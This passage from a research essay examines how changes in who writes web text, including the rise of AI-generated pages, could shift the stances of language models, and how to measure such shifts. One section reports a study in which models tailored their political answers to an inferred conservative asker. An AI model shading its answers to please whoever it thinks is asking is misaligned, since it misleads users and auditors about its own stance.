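The researchers conclude that bias grows before damage appears on the usual measures. The first round supports this, since the gap widened while the model's general knowledge hardly changed. The later rounds are less clear. With new biographies, the gap eventually shrank, but by then the model did no better than guessing on MMLU. Its ability to predict text kept improving, but the researchers measured this on each round's own AI-generated text, which is easy to predict.

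Both experiments trained small models almost entirely on their own output. This corresponds to *a* close to 1 in the formula, where the bias grows every round and never levels off. The experiments show that models can amplify a bias, but they provide little evidence of how fast that would happen with a corpus that is still mostly human-written.

### What AI-generated text favors

GPT-2 drifted to the right because it already leaned that way, and today's assistants may lean differently. For *Quantifying Generative Media Bias*, Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024) had nine models write 56,700 news articles from descriptions of 2,100 human ones. Unlike the base models, the post-trained models showed a consistent political bias. This fits Aldahoul and colleagues' finding that post-training moved three models to the left. People publish text from assistants and hardly ever from base models, so post-training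 is a likely source of the b in the formula.

On specific questions, AI-generated text tends to be agreeable and mild. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) gave five leading models the questions from 195 online New York Times debates among invited writers. On yes-or-no questions, 56% of the AI essays supported the proposition, compared with 50% of the human essays. 63% of the AI essays took a strong position, compared with 76% of the human essays. A tendency to agree has no fixed political direction. A model with this tendency would tend to favor rent control if asked whether to introduce it, and to oppose it if asked whether to abolish it.

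AI-generated web pages are also more cheerful. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled English websites published between 2022 and 2025. Sites with AI-generated text scored 0.70 on a measure of positive sentiment, compared with 0.34 for other sites. Advertising may explain part of this gap, because many AI-generated pages advertise something and advertisements were already cheerful before ChatGPT. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), a survey of earlier studies, found that AI-generated text is consistently more neutral than human text but that the results on positive sentiment conflict. A later model would learn little about politics from roofers' upbeat home pages, but thousands of such pages could teach it to describe products more favorably.

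### Which arguments disappear

The evidence for a loss of minority views is stronger than the evidence for a shifted average. In the New York Times debates, 65% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, meaning no other writer in the same debate made substantially the same one. Among the AI essays, the figure was 3%. In a debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models typically answered that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop worrying about sterility. Two of the nine human writers made the same argument. The others raised points such as the religious meaning of purification and how much ideas of cleanliness differ between cultures.

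The comparison exaggerates the difference. A newspaper that organizes a debate has good reason to invite people who disagree, so nine random readers would probably have repeated each other more. The researchers also used only the most typical argument from each model, which hides some of the variety in its answers. Even so, five models from competing companies agreed far more than one would want from a replacement for an opinion page. Choosing the writers is also paid editorial work, which is lost when the page closes.

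The researchers also gave the models a human writer's main argument, tone and background and asked for an essay from that person's perspective. The supporting reasons were more varied than without this guidance, but still less varied than the reasons people wrote themselves. The models tended to give general, hedged reasons, while people gave more concrete ones that were specific to the topic. A senator's AI-drafted op-ed could therefore take the senator's stance but support it with the same reasons as everyone else's AI-drafted op-eds.

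### Writing with AI's help

Most people edit what a chatbot gives them, and their edits restore some of the variety that its drafts lack. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two randomized trials in which 200 people wrote short stories and 400 wrote sales pitches for a camera, with or without an AI assistant. The assistant's complete drafts were very similar to one another, and many of its stories began with "I woke up". The versions people submitted after editing were much more varied, though still more alike than those of people who wrote alone.

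The researchers also paid some participants for originality and others for technical quality. Among those with AI, the ones paid for originality wrote more varied pitches. Their stories also tended to be more varied, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants with more AI experience relied more on its suggestions and produced more similar texts, so the similarity may not fade as people get used to the tools. A columnist who needs to stand out has much more reason to resist a chatbot's suggestions than someone filling a company's website on a tight deadline.

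It is harder to tell whether the similarity extends to opinions, because stories and camera pitches contain few of them. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) provides more direct evidence. In its experiment, heavy use of AI led to almost 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the assigned question. When the researchers asked models to correct only the grammar of essays from 2021, the edits still changed the meaning significantly. Some writers of the neutral essays may have accepted a cautious draft without changing their minds, but a later model learns from the published text either way.

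Dolezal and colleagues found that, across the web as a whole, pages with AI-generated text were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were. Subject matter could explain part of this if people mainly use AI for a few kinds of page. They found no significant evidence that writing styles were converging as AI-generated text became more common, although 83% of the American adults they surveyed thought this was happening. The public may be worrying about the wrong thing, since the range of arguments seems to be narrowing more clearly than the range of styles.

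### When people adopt a model's opinions

Readers can pick up a model's stance and then repeat it in their own writing. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports a randomized experiment with 2,004 people, in which those who saw an AI summary above or among mock search results moved toward the summary's position. The study didn't track what participants later wrote, so it supports only the first of these steps.

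Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, studied what could happen if this continued for a long time. In their mathematical model, people report their beliefs to an AI, which combines them and sends back the result. Each person takes the answer for independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they and everyone else had already told the AI. The group becomes certain of something false if

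number of people × the AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI > 1

With 100 people, trust levels just above 0.1 are enough, where 1 means giving someone else's belief as much weight as one's own. The researchers acknowledge that people can check facts and that trust in each person may shrink as the group grows.

They also simulated 100 people with a language model. Opinions about the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg started in two camps and ended in one tight cluster after 200 rounds. But language models played both the people and the AI, and they may be easier to persuade than real people. In real conversations with ChatGPT, the variety of concepts in users' messages dropped after some new versions came out, though in other cases it increased over time. A new version may also attract different users, which could change the messages even if no user's views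 changed.

The simple formula can include this effect. Suppose human writers move a fifth of the way from their own stance toward the model's. The lasting offset becomes

b/((1 − a)(1 − 0.2))

When b is 0.1 and a is 0.75, the model ends up 0.50 from people's original stance instead of 0.40, and human writing moves by 0.10. Comparing the model with current human writing still gives a gap of 0.40, which leaves out the other 0.10 of the model's distance from the original stance.

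### Filtering and deliberately made text

Removing AI-generated text from a corpus would shrink the offset and let changes in human writing reach models faster, but that text is hard to find. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper proposing a detection method, says that developers must presume any large crawl contains an unknown amount. They can rely on dates to identify text from before ChatGPT, but that doesn't help with new subjects. Dolezal and colleagues note that AI helps non-native speakers take part in public discussion. A filter that removes everything a chatbot has revised would also remove the opinions they express with its help.

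A developer could instead keep only the AI-generated text that passes a check. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) cites research in which careful selection reduced the harm from such text or even made models better than they would have been without it. But the effect depends on what the check rewards. The evaluators that Kim, Chang and colleagues used to predict human preferences favored common arguments over unusual ones and AI essays over human essays. A quality filter with the same bias would speed up the loss of minority views.

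Developers can also generate text to correct an imbalance. Tice and colleagues changed a model's behavior with stories about well-behaved AI, so a developer could in principle choose b instead of inheriting it. Averages seem fairly easy to fix. When Kim, Chang and colleagues asked each model for a varied set of essays, support for the propositions fell from 56% to just under 50%, almost exactly the human figure.

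Missing arguments are harder to restore. Each model's varied essays covered only about half of the distinct human arguments, and all five models' essays together covered 74%. The combined essays included 98% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 68% of those that one person had made. Having models write as invented characters helps up to a point. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), online discussions became broader when AI participants had varied backgrounds, but adding more characters from underrepresented groups did not broaden them further.

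Another approach is to have a model rewrite human pages, so that people still supply the content. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) tests this on a large scale. One of its datasets contains more than 10 million documents that a Llama model rewrote as tutorials. Rewriting could help a plainly written local newsletter pass a filter for educational text. But two tenants' objections would add little to a tutorial on how councils approve housing, so the model might well leave them out.

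## How can a shift in the corpus be measured?

No published study appears to have tracked, year by year, both who writes the text in a training corpus and what stances they take, but the methods exist, mostly in survey statistics and demography. A researcher would sample dated pages, classify each by type of writer, subject and stance, correct for errors, and then split the change in average stance into two parts. The composition effect comes from changes in each group's share of the text, as when press officers replace reporters. The within-group effect comes from changes in what a group says. This would measure supply and selection, the second and third links in the chain, but not what a model learns from the text.

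### Drawing a dated sample

Simple random sampling works well for common kinds of page but badly for rare ones. Bestvater and colleagues drew 10,000 English pages at random from each of 49 crawls, which was enough to estimate how common AI-generated text is. But highly rated news sources supplied only 0.26% of the tokens in a 2025 crawl. If their share of pages is similar, a sample of 10,000 pages would include about 26 of theirs, too few to reveal much about their stances.

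The usual solution is to sample rare groups more heavily and then correct for the oversampling. Visokay and colleagues did this for well-linked sites. From each crawl they took all of the roughly 900 most central domains and some of the others, then drew random pages within each domain. They recorded the chance of selection at both stages. A page's overall chance of selection is the product of the two, and its weight in the results is 1 divided by that product.

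For example, a researcher might sample one in 100 pages from every newspaper site, but one in ten pages from only one in 1,000 small-business sites. Each newspaper page would then stand for 100 pages, and each small-business page for 10,000. Without these weights, the sample would overstate the number of newspaper pages relative to small-business pages by a factor of 100. Because models train on tokens, the researcher should also multiply each weight by the page's length in tokens.

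Dating pages is harder, because a crawl records when the crawler visited a page, and a page visited in 2026 may be ten years old. Most pages carry no publication date, and those that do aren't typical of the web. The choice of date matters a lot. For example, Bestvater and colleagues found AI use to be far more common on pages dated after ChatGPT's release than on all pages. A researcher can use the visit date to study what a corpus built today would contain, or the publication date to study what people are writing now. An undated page must have existed by the time of the earliest crawl that includes it, but it could be much older.

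### Identifying the writer

Web pages don't state in any standard form who wrote them, so *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) uses the pages on which websites describe themselves. It pairs each of these pages, collected from 10.3 million English-language sites in Common Crawl, with another page from the same site. A classifier that relied on pronouns and personal names assigned 7.7 million of the sites to organizations and 2.6 million to individuals. Another program looked for statements such as "I am a photographer" and found at least one occupation or other social role for 77.7% of the individuals.

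These categories are too broad for studying the decline of paid writing, because "organization" covers a newspaper, a press office and a furniture shop. A researcher could separate them by matching web addresses to lists of news outlets, government bodies and partisan sites, and use self-descriptions for the rest. The researcher should report the sites that remain unidentified as a separate group, since leaving them out would inflate every other group's share.

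Comparing the groups before and after filtering can also show how much of a change comes from the filters. Lucy and colleagues expected quality filters to favor organizations, which can afford editors, but the filters generally favored individuals. One widely used set of rules removed 28.3% of organizations' pages and 25.9% of individuals' pages. A copy of the GPT-3 filter also favored reporters. When set to keep only the highest-scoring tenth of all pages, it kept 38% of those from people who called themselves correspondents.

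Bylines help where they exist, but they can mislead. Some McClatchy papers printed an editor's name on text a program had generated, and one romance author used 21 pen names. AI use therefore needs a label separate from the one for the source. A press release that a press officer drafted with a chatbot comes from a press office and is also AI-generated. If researchers could apply only one label and chose the AI one, press offices might seem to be disappearing even while they published more.

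Republished text can also distort the results. If 40 local news sites print the same press release, labeling pages by site would credit it to 40 newsrooms. A researcher can search for long shared passages and credit every copy to the earliest known source. Counting the release once better reflects what people write, but counting every copy left in the corpus better reflects what a model learns from.

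Lucy and colleagues chose not to infer writers' race or gender, because people seldom state them on such pages and software could easily get them wrong. Even their test for whether a site belonged to an individual relied on common pronouns, so it probably mishandled some sites by nonbinary people. They advise anyone using the data to report only totals and to paraphrase quotations, so that readers can't trace a person. A list of bloggers with their guessed politics or religion could also put them at risk, even though they published the text themselves.

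A safer approach is to take demographic figures from surveys of each group of writers and use the corpus only to measure how much text the group supplies. The American Journalist survey, for instance, records gender, so researchers don't have to guess the gender of individual reporters. However, the journalists who answer surveys may not be the ones whose stories reach the corpus.

### Correcting for hidden AI use

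AI detectors miss some AI-generated pages and wrongly flag some human ones. Sensitivity is the share of AI-generated pages that a detector flags, and specificity is the share of human pages that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged share is therefore a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the true share gives

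true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 flags 27% of pages. The true share of AI-generated pages is then (0.27 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03), or 27.6%. In a sample of 1,000 pages, about 276 would be AI-generated. The detector would catch 248 of those and wrongly flag 22 of the other 724, for a total of 270.

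The correction is small in this example only because the misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. Small changes in specificity move the answer, and they matter most when AI-generated text is rare:

| Specificity | True share if the detector flags 27% | True share if it flags 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 29.2% | 4.5% |
| 0.97 | 27.6% | 2.3% |
| 0.95 | 25.9% | 0% |

If a detector flags 5% of pages as AI-written, a specificity of 0.99 implies that some of them really are, but at 0.95 false positives alone could account for every flag. Early trends, and trends on government and university sites, are therefore especially uncertain.

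Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction to estimate AI's share of the web. They measured false alarms on pages crawled before 2022, when hardly any AI-generated text was online. They had set their main detector to flag 1% of the human text in standard test collections, but it flagged 4.5% of the English-only web pages and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. The developer's newer commercial detector flagged only two of 20,100 such pages, which suggests that the earlier flags were false alarms.

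An error like that can ruin a comparison between groups. If the detector flagged 35% of bilingual pages and had a sensitivity of 0.90, a researcher who trusted the 1% false-alarm rate would conclude that AI had written or revised 38% of them. With the measured rate of 28.5%, the estimate would be 11%.

Sensitivity is harder to measure because nobody has a large sample of web pages known to be AI-generated. Researchers rely on test collections, which may contain text from older models. A detector may also have been trained on part of a collection. When Visokay and colleagues excluded one such overlap, their main detector's sensitivity on English text fell from 0.899 to 0.725. Using the higher figure would have understated the share of AI-generated text by roughly 20%.

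The formula corrects a group's total but doesn't show which pages the detector got wrong. In the example with 27% flagged, about 92% of the flagged pages are AI-generated, so their average stance is a fair guide to that of AI-generated text. If the same detector flagged 5% of pages, only 41% of those would be AI-generated, and their average stance would mostly reflect human writers.

### Classifying subject and stance

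A stance score only makes sense for a stated issue, so the researcher has to find the pages about that issue before scoring them from −1 to +1. Recording whom each page quotes is also useful, because the average stance wouldn't show that something like the tenants' objections had disappeared.

Language models can label millions of pages cheaply, but small errors in their labels can lead to wrong conclusions. For *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues repeated 37 labeling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 language models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models' labels led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and small models' labels did so about half the time. Error rates ranged from 5% for detecting humor to over 65% for some ideology or framing classification tasks. The labels more often hid a real difference than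 produced a false one.

Those models are more than a year old, and current ones probably label text more accurately. This may reduce the risk less than expected, because accuracy explained only a small part of it. The strongest predictor was how close a result was to the threshold of statistical significance, where error rates approached 70%. A slow drift in the corpus would often produce such borderline results.

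Researchers can also get the answer they want by trying several models and wordings of the instructions. Baumann and colleagues could produce a statistically significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed. Anyone measuring a politically sensitive trend should therefore publish their choice of model and instructions before seeing the results.

A classifier can be biased, as Ceron and colleagues' was when it missed more left-leaning than right-leaning documents. A constant bias has little effect on comparisons over time. If every page scores 0.05 too high in both years, the measured change is still correct. But a bias that differs between groups can produce a false shift when the mix of groups changes. Suppose journalists and creators both have a true average stance of −0.10, but the classifier misreads creators' irony and scores them at 0. If creators'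 share rises from 20% to 50%, the measured average moves from −0.08 to −0.05 even though nobody's views have changed.

Labeling errors can also change over time. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) compared how people and language models labeled political news. On partisan topics where both human and model labels showed a link between an article's sentiment and its perceived ideology, the link had the same direction in all of them. But models without extra training on human labels exaggerated its strength. Such a model could mislabel articles when a topic becomes less polarized, because it would still treat a negative tone as a sign of ideology.

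### Correcting the stance scores

Expert labels on a small subset of pages can correct the classifier's scores on all of them. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) develops a method of this kind, in which researchers choose the subset at random with known probabilities. In its simplest form,

corrected average = classifier's average on all pages + average of (expert score − classifier score) on the labeled pages

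Suppose the classifier's average over 100,000 pages is −0.02, and experts label 500 of those pages at random. If the experts' scores average 0.04 higher than the classifier's on those 500 pages, the corrected stance is +0.02. A poor classifier doesn't bias this result, but it does make it less precise. If the gap between expert and classifier has a standard deviation of 0.5 across pages, 500 labels give a standard error of about 0.022, which is about as large as the corrected stance. For a change of 0.02 between two years to be twice its standard error, experts would need to label about 5,000 pages from each year.

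Baumann and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Correction methods brought false discoveries down to the expected rate but could raise the rate of missed effects by as much as 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels alone gave false discoveries in about 10% of cases, compared with 30% to 40% for combined human and AI labels without a correction.

*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) deals with the fact that experts make mistakes too. If all the experts share a political outlook, the correction can replace the classifier's lean with theirs. Having people with different politics label the same pages would at least show where they disagree. In Ceron and colleagues' study, two annotators agreed closely on environmental policy but much less on financial policy, so a trend in views on the environment would be easier to trust.

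### Splitting the change into two parts

Demographers have long faced a similar problem with death rates. A country's death rate can rise because people of a given age are dying more often, or simply because the population is older. According to *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, Kitagawa developed a technique for separating such causes of a difference between two rates. *Stillbirth rate trends across 25 European countries between 2010 and 2021* uses it to separate changes in mothers' ages and in multiple births from changes in risk. Applied to stance, it gives

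change in average stance = Σ (change in share × average stance) + Σ (average share × change in stance)

Both sums are over the groups of writers, and each "average" is the mean of a group's earlier and later values. The first sum is the composition effect and the second is the within-group effect.

In a hypothetical case, journalists' share of the text falls from 40% to 25% while their stance stays at −0.20. Creators' share falls from 60% to 50%, and their stance moves from +0.10 to +0.15. AI-generated text rises from 0% to 25%, with a stance of −0.10.

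| Group | Change in share | Average stance | Composition effect | Average share | Change in stance | Within-group effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | −0.15 | −0.20 | +0.0300 | 0.325 | 0 | 0 |
| Creators | −0.10 | +0.125 | −0.0125 | 0.55 | +0.05 | +0.0275 |
| AI-generated text | +0.25 | −0.10 | −0.0250 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | | −0.0075 | | | +0.0275 |

The average stance rises from −0.02 to 0 because creators' stance changed. That change more than offset a slight drop caused by changes in who writes. Someone who knew only that journalists' share of the corpus had fallen and that the average had risen might wrongly attribute the rise to the loss of journalists.

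The totals are more meaningful than the individual entries in the composition column. If the same stances were scored from 0 to 2 instead of −1 to +1, the journalists' entry would change from +0.03 to −0.12, but the total would still be −0.0075. The effect of losing journalists depends on who replaces them, so no single row can measure it.

A new group such as AI-generated text has no stance to measure in the earlier year, so the table uses its later stance of −0.10 for both years. Using a neutral starting stance of 0 instead would change the composition effect to +0.005 and the within-group effect to +0.015. The total would be the same, but the composition effect would have the opposite sign. The simplest approach for a new group is therefore to use its first observed stance in both years and state that assumption.

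Hidden AI use can distort the estimates even more. If the researcher mistakes all the AI-generated text for creators' work, creators' share of the text appears to grow from 60% to 75%, and their stance appears to fall from +0.10 to about +0.07. The estimated composition effect becomes +0.0425 and the within-group effect −0.0225. Both have the wrong sign, although their total is still correct. A study can therefore measure a shift in the corpus without identifying writers reliably, but it needs to identify them reliably to explain the shift.

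Even a correct split doesn't show what caused the shift. *The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer's disease* uses the same technique and warns of this limitation. Journalists' share of the corpus would fall in the same way whether their newspapers had closed, put up paywalls or barred the crawler.

The within-group effect includes any change in creators' average stance, which may move because existing creators change their minds or because new ones with different opinions join. Underwood, Kiley and colleagues (2022), in *Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture*, examined a similar question in 10,830 works of fiction from 1880 to 1999. For slightly more than half of the change that time could explain, an author's year of birth was a better explanation than the year a book came out. Literature changed largely because new authors replaced old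 ones. Following the same newsletters for several years would show whether this is also true of creators.

### How three real corpora have changed

*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that training text changes over time. The paper studies three corpora built from Common Crawl with different filters: FineWeb-Edu (2013 to 2025), DCLM-Baseline (2013 to 2022) and Nemotron-CC (2013 to 2024). It compares the documents from each crawl year with those from 2013.

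In all three corpora, documents grew longer and easier to compress, which usually means the text had become more repetitive or predictable. The mix of subjects and the syntax both moved steadily away from those of 2013. The researchers measured syntax by the proportions of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. To measure meaning, they used a program that turns each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which is similar for documents with similar meanings. The average embedding also drifted further from its starting point almost every year. By the end, the drift within a single corpus was about as large as the difference between DCLM and Nemotron in 2013.

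Most of this drift began well before ChatGPT. A detector's estimate of AI-generated text in FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron stayed flat until late 2022 and then rose sharply, as did the use of typical chatbot expressions such as "delve" and "rich tapestry". AI may have sped up the drift in recent years, but it can't have started it. The filters don't seem to explain it either, since average quality scores in FineWeb-Edu and DCLM hardly changed from year to year.

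The researchers then tested whether the drift matters to a model. For each corpus, they trained a separate model with 411 million parameters on about 8.2 billion tokens from each year, and tested every model on text from every year. Some years' text is harder to predict than others', so they compared each model with the one trained on the test year itself:

excess loss = penalty of the model trained on year s, tested on year t − penalty of the model trained and tested on year t

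Loss is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly. If a model trained on 2015 text had a loss of 3.10 on 2023 text, and a model trained on 2023 text had a loss of 3.00 on the same text, the excess loss would be 0.10. In all three corpora, the excess loss was smallest for neighboring years and grew smoothly as the years got further apart. Models also did worse on text written after their training data than on text written before it, which makes sense because text can refer to earlier events but not later ones.

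These results give developers a reason to favor recent text. In another experiment, models trained only on the last five years of FineWeb usually predicted the next year's web text and medical abstracts better than models trained on everything up to that point, but they had no clear advantage on scientific preprints. Thomas and colleagues suggest keeping old text but showing it to models less often. If developers did this, changes in who writes would affect models sooner than if text from every year were weighted equally.

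Thomas and colleagues also found that test results go out of date. Across 19 models and 12 dated collections of test questions, the previous year's score predicted the next year's with about a third less error than an average of all earlier years did. A stance classifier may well have the same problem, so experts should label new pages every year instead of relying on an old test.

### Why the drift doesn't reveal its cause

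None of these measurements shows who wrote the text or what views it expressed. A model trained on 2015 text would do worse on text from 2021 partly because the word "Covid" was missing from its training data, whatever the writers' opinions were. Newspapers cut jobs throughout the period, so the loss of reporters could have contributed to the change in subjects, but so could new industries, new website designs and better software for extracting text.

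Changes in the crawler can also look like changes in the web. The sharpest yearly change in all three corpora came in 2017, when the number of distinct sites doubled in FineWeb and tripled in the other two. Thomas and colleagues link this jump to wider crawling. Common Crawl's *January 2017 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2017) announced that the archive had added all accessible pages within two links of the million most popular domains, as ranked by the company Alexa. A researcher who didn't know this might have mistaken the jump for the arrival of millions of new writers.

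Smaller technical changes can have similar effects. In March 2025, Common Crawl raised its page size limit, beyond which it cuts off the rest of a page, from one megabyte to five. Pages that had lost their endings could then appear in full, so documents might seem to have grown longer even if people weren't writing more.

One remedy is to follow a fixed set of sites through every crawl. If their subjects and stances change while the crawler visits the same parts of each site, wider coverage can't be the reason. But a fixed set leaves out new sites, including the newsletters and AI-generated sites that are a large part of what the researcher wants to measure. Comparing the fixed set with the full corpus would show how much of the change comes from sites entering and leaving.

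When a site disappears from Common Crawl, the archive's records can help explain why, because they include each site's robots.txt file and the responses to failed requests. A newspaper whose robots.txt file now bars the crawler has probably withdrawn its permission, while one whose address returns only errors may have closed. The corpus loses the paper's new stories in both cases, but they stop being written only if the paper has closed.

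## How can a shift in models be traced to the writers?

A newer model might describe landlords more favorably than an older one because the mix of writers in its training text changed, because public opinion changed, or because the developer used different post-training. To tell these causes apart, researchers need a reliable measure of the stances in a model's answers and an experiment that changes only who wrote the training text. Methods for both exist, but nobody appears to have combined them to study the loss of paid writers. These methods apply to pretraining and post-training, the last two links in the chain.

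### Comparing a model's answers with a survey

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that many later studies build on. The researchers gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew polls of Americans and recorded the probability that each model assigned to each answer letter as its next token. They set aside the option to refuse and scaled the other probabilities to add up to 100%. They could then compare this distribution with the answers of all Americans, or of one of 60 groups such as Democrats or people over 65. They call the distribution the model's opinions, but only as shorthand, since they don't think a model has opinions of its own.

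The score for one question is

score = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

where N is the number of possible answers, and the distance is the smallest amount of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves. (Statisticians call this the 1-Wasserstein distance.) Suppose a survey asks whether the council should limit rents a lot, a little or not at all. People answer 50%, 30% and 20%, and the model answers 20%, 30% and 50%. To match people's answers, 0.3 of the model's probability has to move two steps, from "not at all" to "a lot", so the distance is 0.6. Dividing by 2, the largest possible distance, gives 0.3, and the score is 0.7. The overall score is the average across questions.

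Counting steps matters because the answers have an order. If everyone in the survey chose "a lot", a model that always chose "a little" would score 0.5, and one that always chose "not at all" would score 0. A measure that ignored the order would treat both models as equally wrong.

The score measures closeness but not direction, so researchers need at least two reference groups to detect a political shift. For example, OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.772 when compared with very conservative Americans and 0.768 with very liberal ones. A later model with post-training, text-davinci-003, scored 0.661 and 0.711. Both scores fell, but the conservative score fell more, which left the later model closer to liberals than to conservatives. A likely reason both fell is that the later model put nearly all its probability on a single answer to some questions, such as over 99% on approving of Joe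 Biden.

### How wording and format change the answers

Small changes in wording can reverse a model's answer. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) tested models on the Political Compass, an online quiz with 62 statements. The researchers asked for the model's "view", "opinion" or "thoughts" in otherwise identical prompts. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 statements and a Mistral model on 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its thoughts, but disagreed when asked for its view. When not forced to choose, even the most compliant model picked none of the four options about a quarter of the time, and some models never picked one.

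The answer format can also create an apparent opinion. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025), models tended to answer "no" whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) calculates that a model that always picks the first option on the Political Compass would appear substantially authoritarian. Averaging over different orders of the options removes this effect. The smallest model in that study scored exactly as a model that ignored the statements would, so experiments that rely on small models may not be measuring opinions.

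A model's answers also depend on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six models 500 of Pew's most partisan questions. When the prompt gave no information about the asker, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70% to 77% of questions. When the prompt came from "a conservative Republican", this fell to between 14% and 43%. Prompts from a progressive Democrat changed the answers much less, partly because the answers were already close to Democrats'. Most models described an unidentified asker as a researcher, pollster or academic. A newer model could therefore appear to have different politics only because it infers a different asker.

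Questionnaires may not predict how a model handles a real decision either. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave models a Swiss election questionnaire and the official booklets for 48 national referendums. The models agreed most with left-wing parties on the questionnaire but with centrist parties on the referendums. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict its votes, but that comparison included only eight models and could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

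Researchers have responded by combining several kinds of test. They ask each question repeatedly, in many wordings and with the options in different orders, and average the results. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) pairs multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones, which are closer to how people use assistants. In the council example, a researcher could ask for a newsletter item about a redevelopment vote and count how often the model mentions the tenants. Röttger and colleagues recommend limiting the conclusion to the kind of use tested, so this result would apply to newsletter items on housing, not to the model's politics in general.

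Comparing two models is safer than claiming where one model stands, because the wording of a test can skew both models' results in the same direction. Barmettler cites research in which differences between models explained over 90% of the variation in political test results, while wording explained less than 2%. But that research compared quite different models. Two models trained on nearly the same text would differ much less, so wording could explain more of the variation in their results.

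### Testing a base model

To find out what pretraining contributed, researchers have to test the base model too, but questionnaires work poorly on base models. In *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, Lerner and Yvon (2026) cite a study that could not measure base models' bias with surveys because the answers changed too much with the wording. They instead use perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. Across ten models and 37 languages, perplexity was higher for texts by far-right and nationalist parties than for texts by social democrats.

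The base and post-trained versions of each model had almost the same pattern of perplexity across parties, with a correlation of 0.99. Lerner and Yvon conclude that this kind of unfairness comes from pretraining and that post-training hardly affects it. However, perplexity measures how familiar a text is to a model, and a model can be familiar with a party's speeches without agreeing with them. For example, a model trained on many articles that quote a party in order to attack it might predict the party's speeches well. Post-training could also completely change an assistant's answers without changing how well it predicts a speech. Perplexity is still useful for comparing two base models on the same text, since any difference must come from the models.

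*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) describes another way to test a model, which is to give it a survey participant's earlier answers and have it predict the next one. This works on both base and post-trained models, but the smaller models, including one with 8 billion parameters, didn't consistently do better than always guessing the most common answer. For small base models, the best option may be to have them continue thousands of unfinished articles, and then to score the results.

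### Why asking about two years isn't enough

*ChronoCulture*, a benchmark published in October 2026, shows that researchers can't represent both periods by asking one current model for typical attitudes in 2010 and 2020. Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) collected 10,360 pairs of survey results from 72 countries. Each pair contains the answers to the same question in the same country in an earlier and a later year. The team asked six models to predict the percentages for both years.

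The models presented changing cultures as largely static. In 80% to 87% of the pairs where attitudes had moved, both of a model's predictions were closer to one year's survey than to the other's. When a model did predict a change, it predicted the direction of large shifts better than their size. When the prompt didn't mention a year, predictions matched the newest survey best in fewer than half of cases. Naming a year improved some predictions and worsened a similar number.

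Saha and colleagues compared full distributions because the most common answer can stay the same even when opinion changes a lot. In Bangladesh, for example, the share of people who said army rule would be "very bad" fell from 70% in 1996 to 39% in 2018, but "very bad" remained the most common answer. The distance between the two years is about 0.25, using the same measure as before but dividing by 3 because there are four options.

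Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, found much the same with four newer models and 40 countries. The models generally placed countries close to their latest surveyed positions, but several years behind them. Developers keep old text in their training data, which could explain the lag, though neither study examined that data. Both studies tested what a model predicts people would say, which can differ from the stance in its own answers. Even so, prompting a current model about 2010 evidently can't recreate a model trained in 2010.

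### Models trained on text from one period

Researchers have therefore trained separate models on text from before a given date. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve such models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. Yan and colleagues built them for finance, so that a model forecasting stock prices couldn't have seen the outcome in its training data, but anyone can download them and test what opinions they express. Thomas and colleagues took a similar approach, using single-year models to study drift in web text.

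A difference between the 2013 and 2024 models would not show that the writers caused it. The dates are approximate, because Yan and colleagues sorted pages by crawl date, not publication date. FineWeb-Edu may also contain little of the local news that has changed most.

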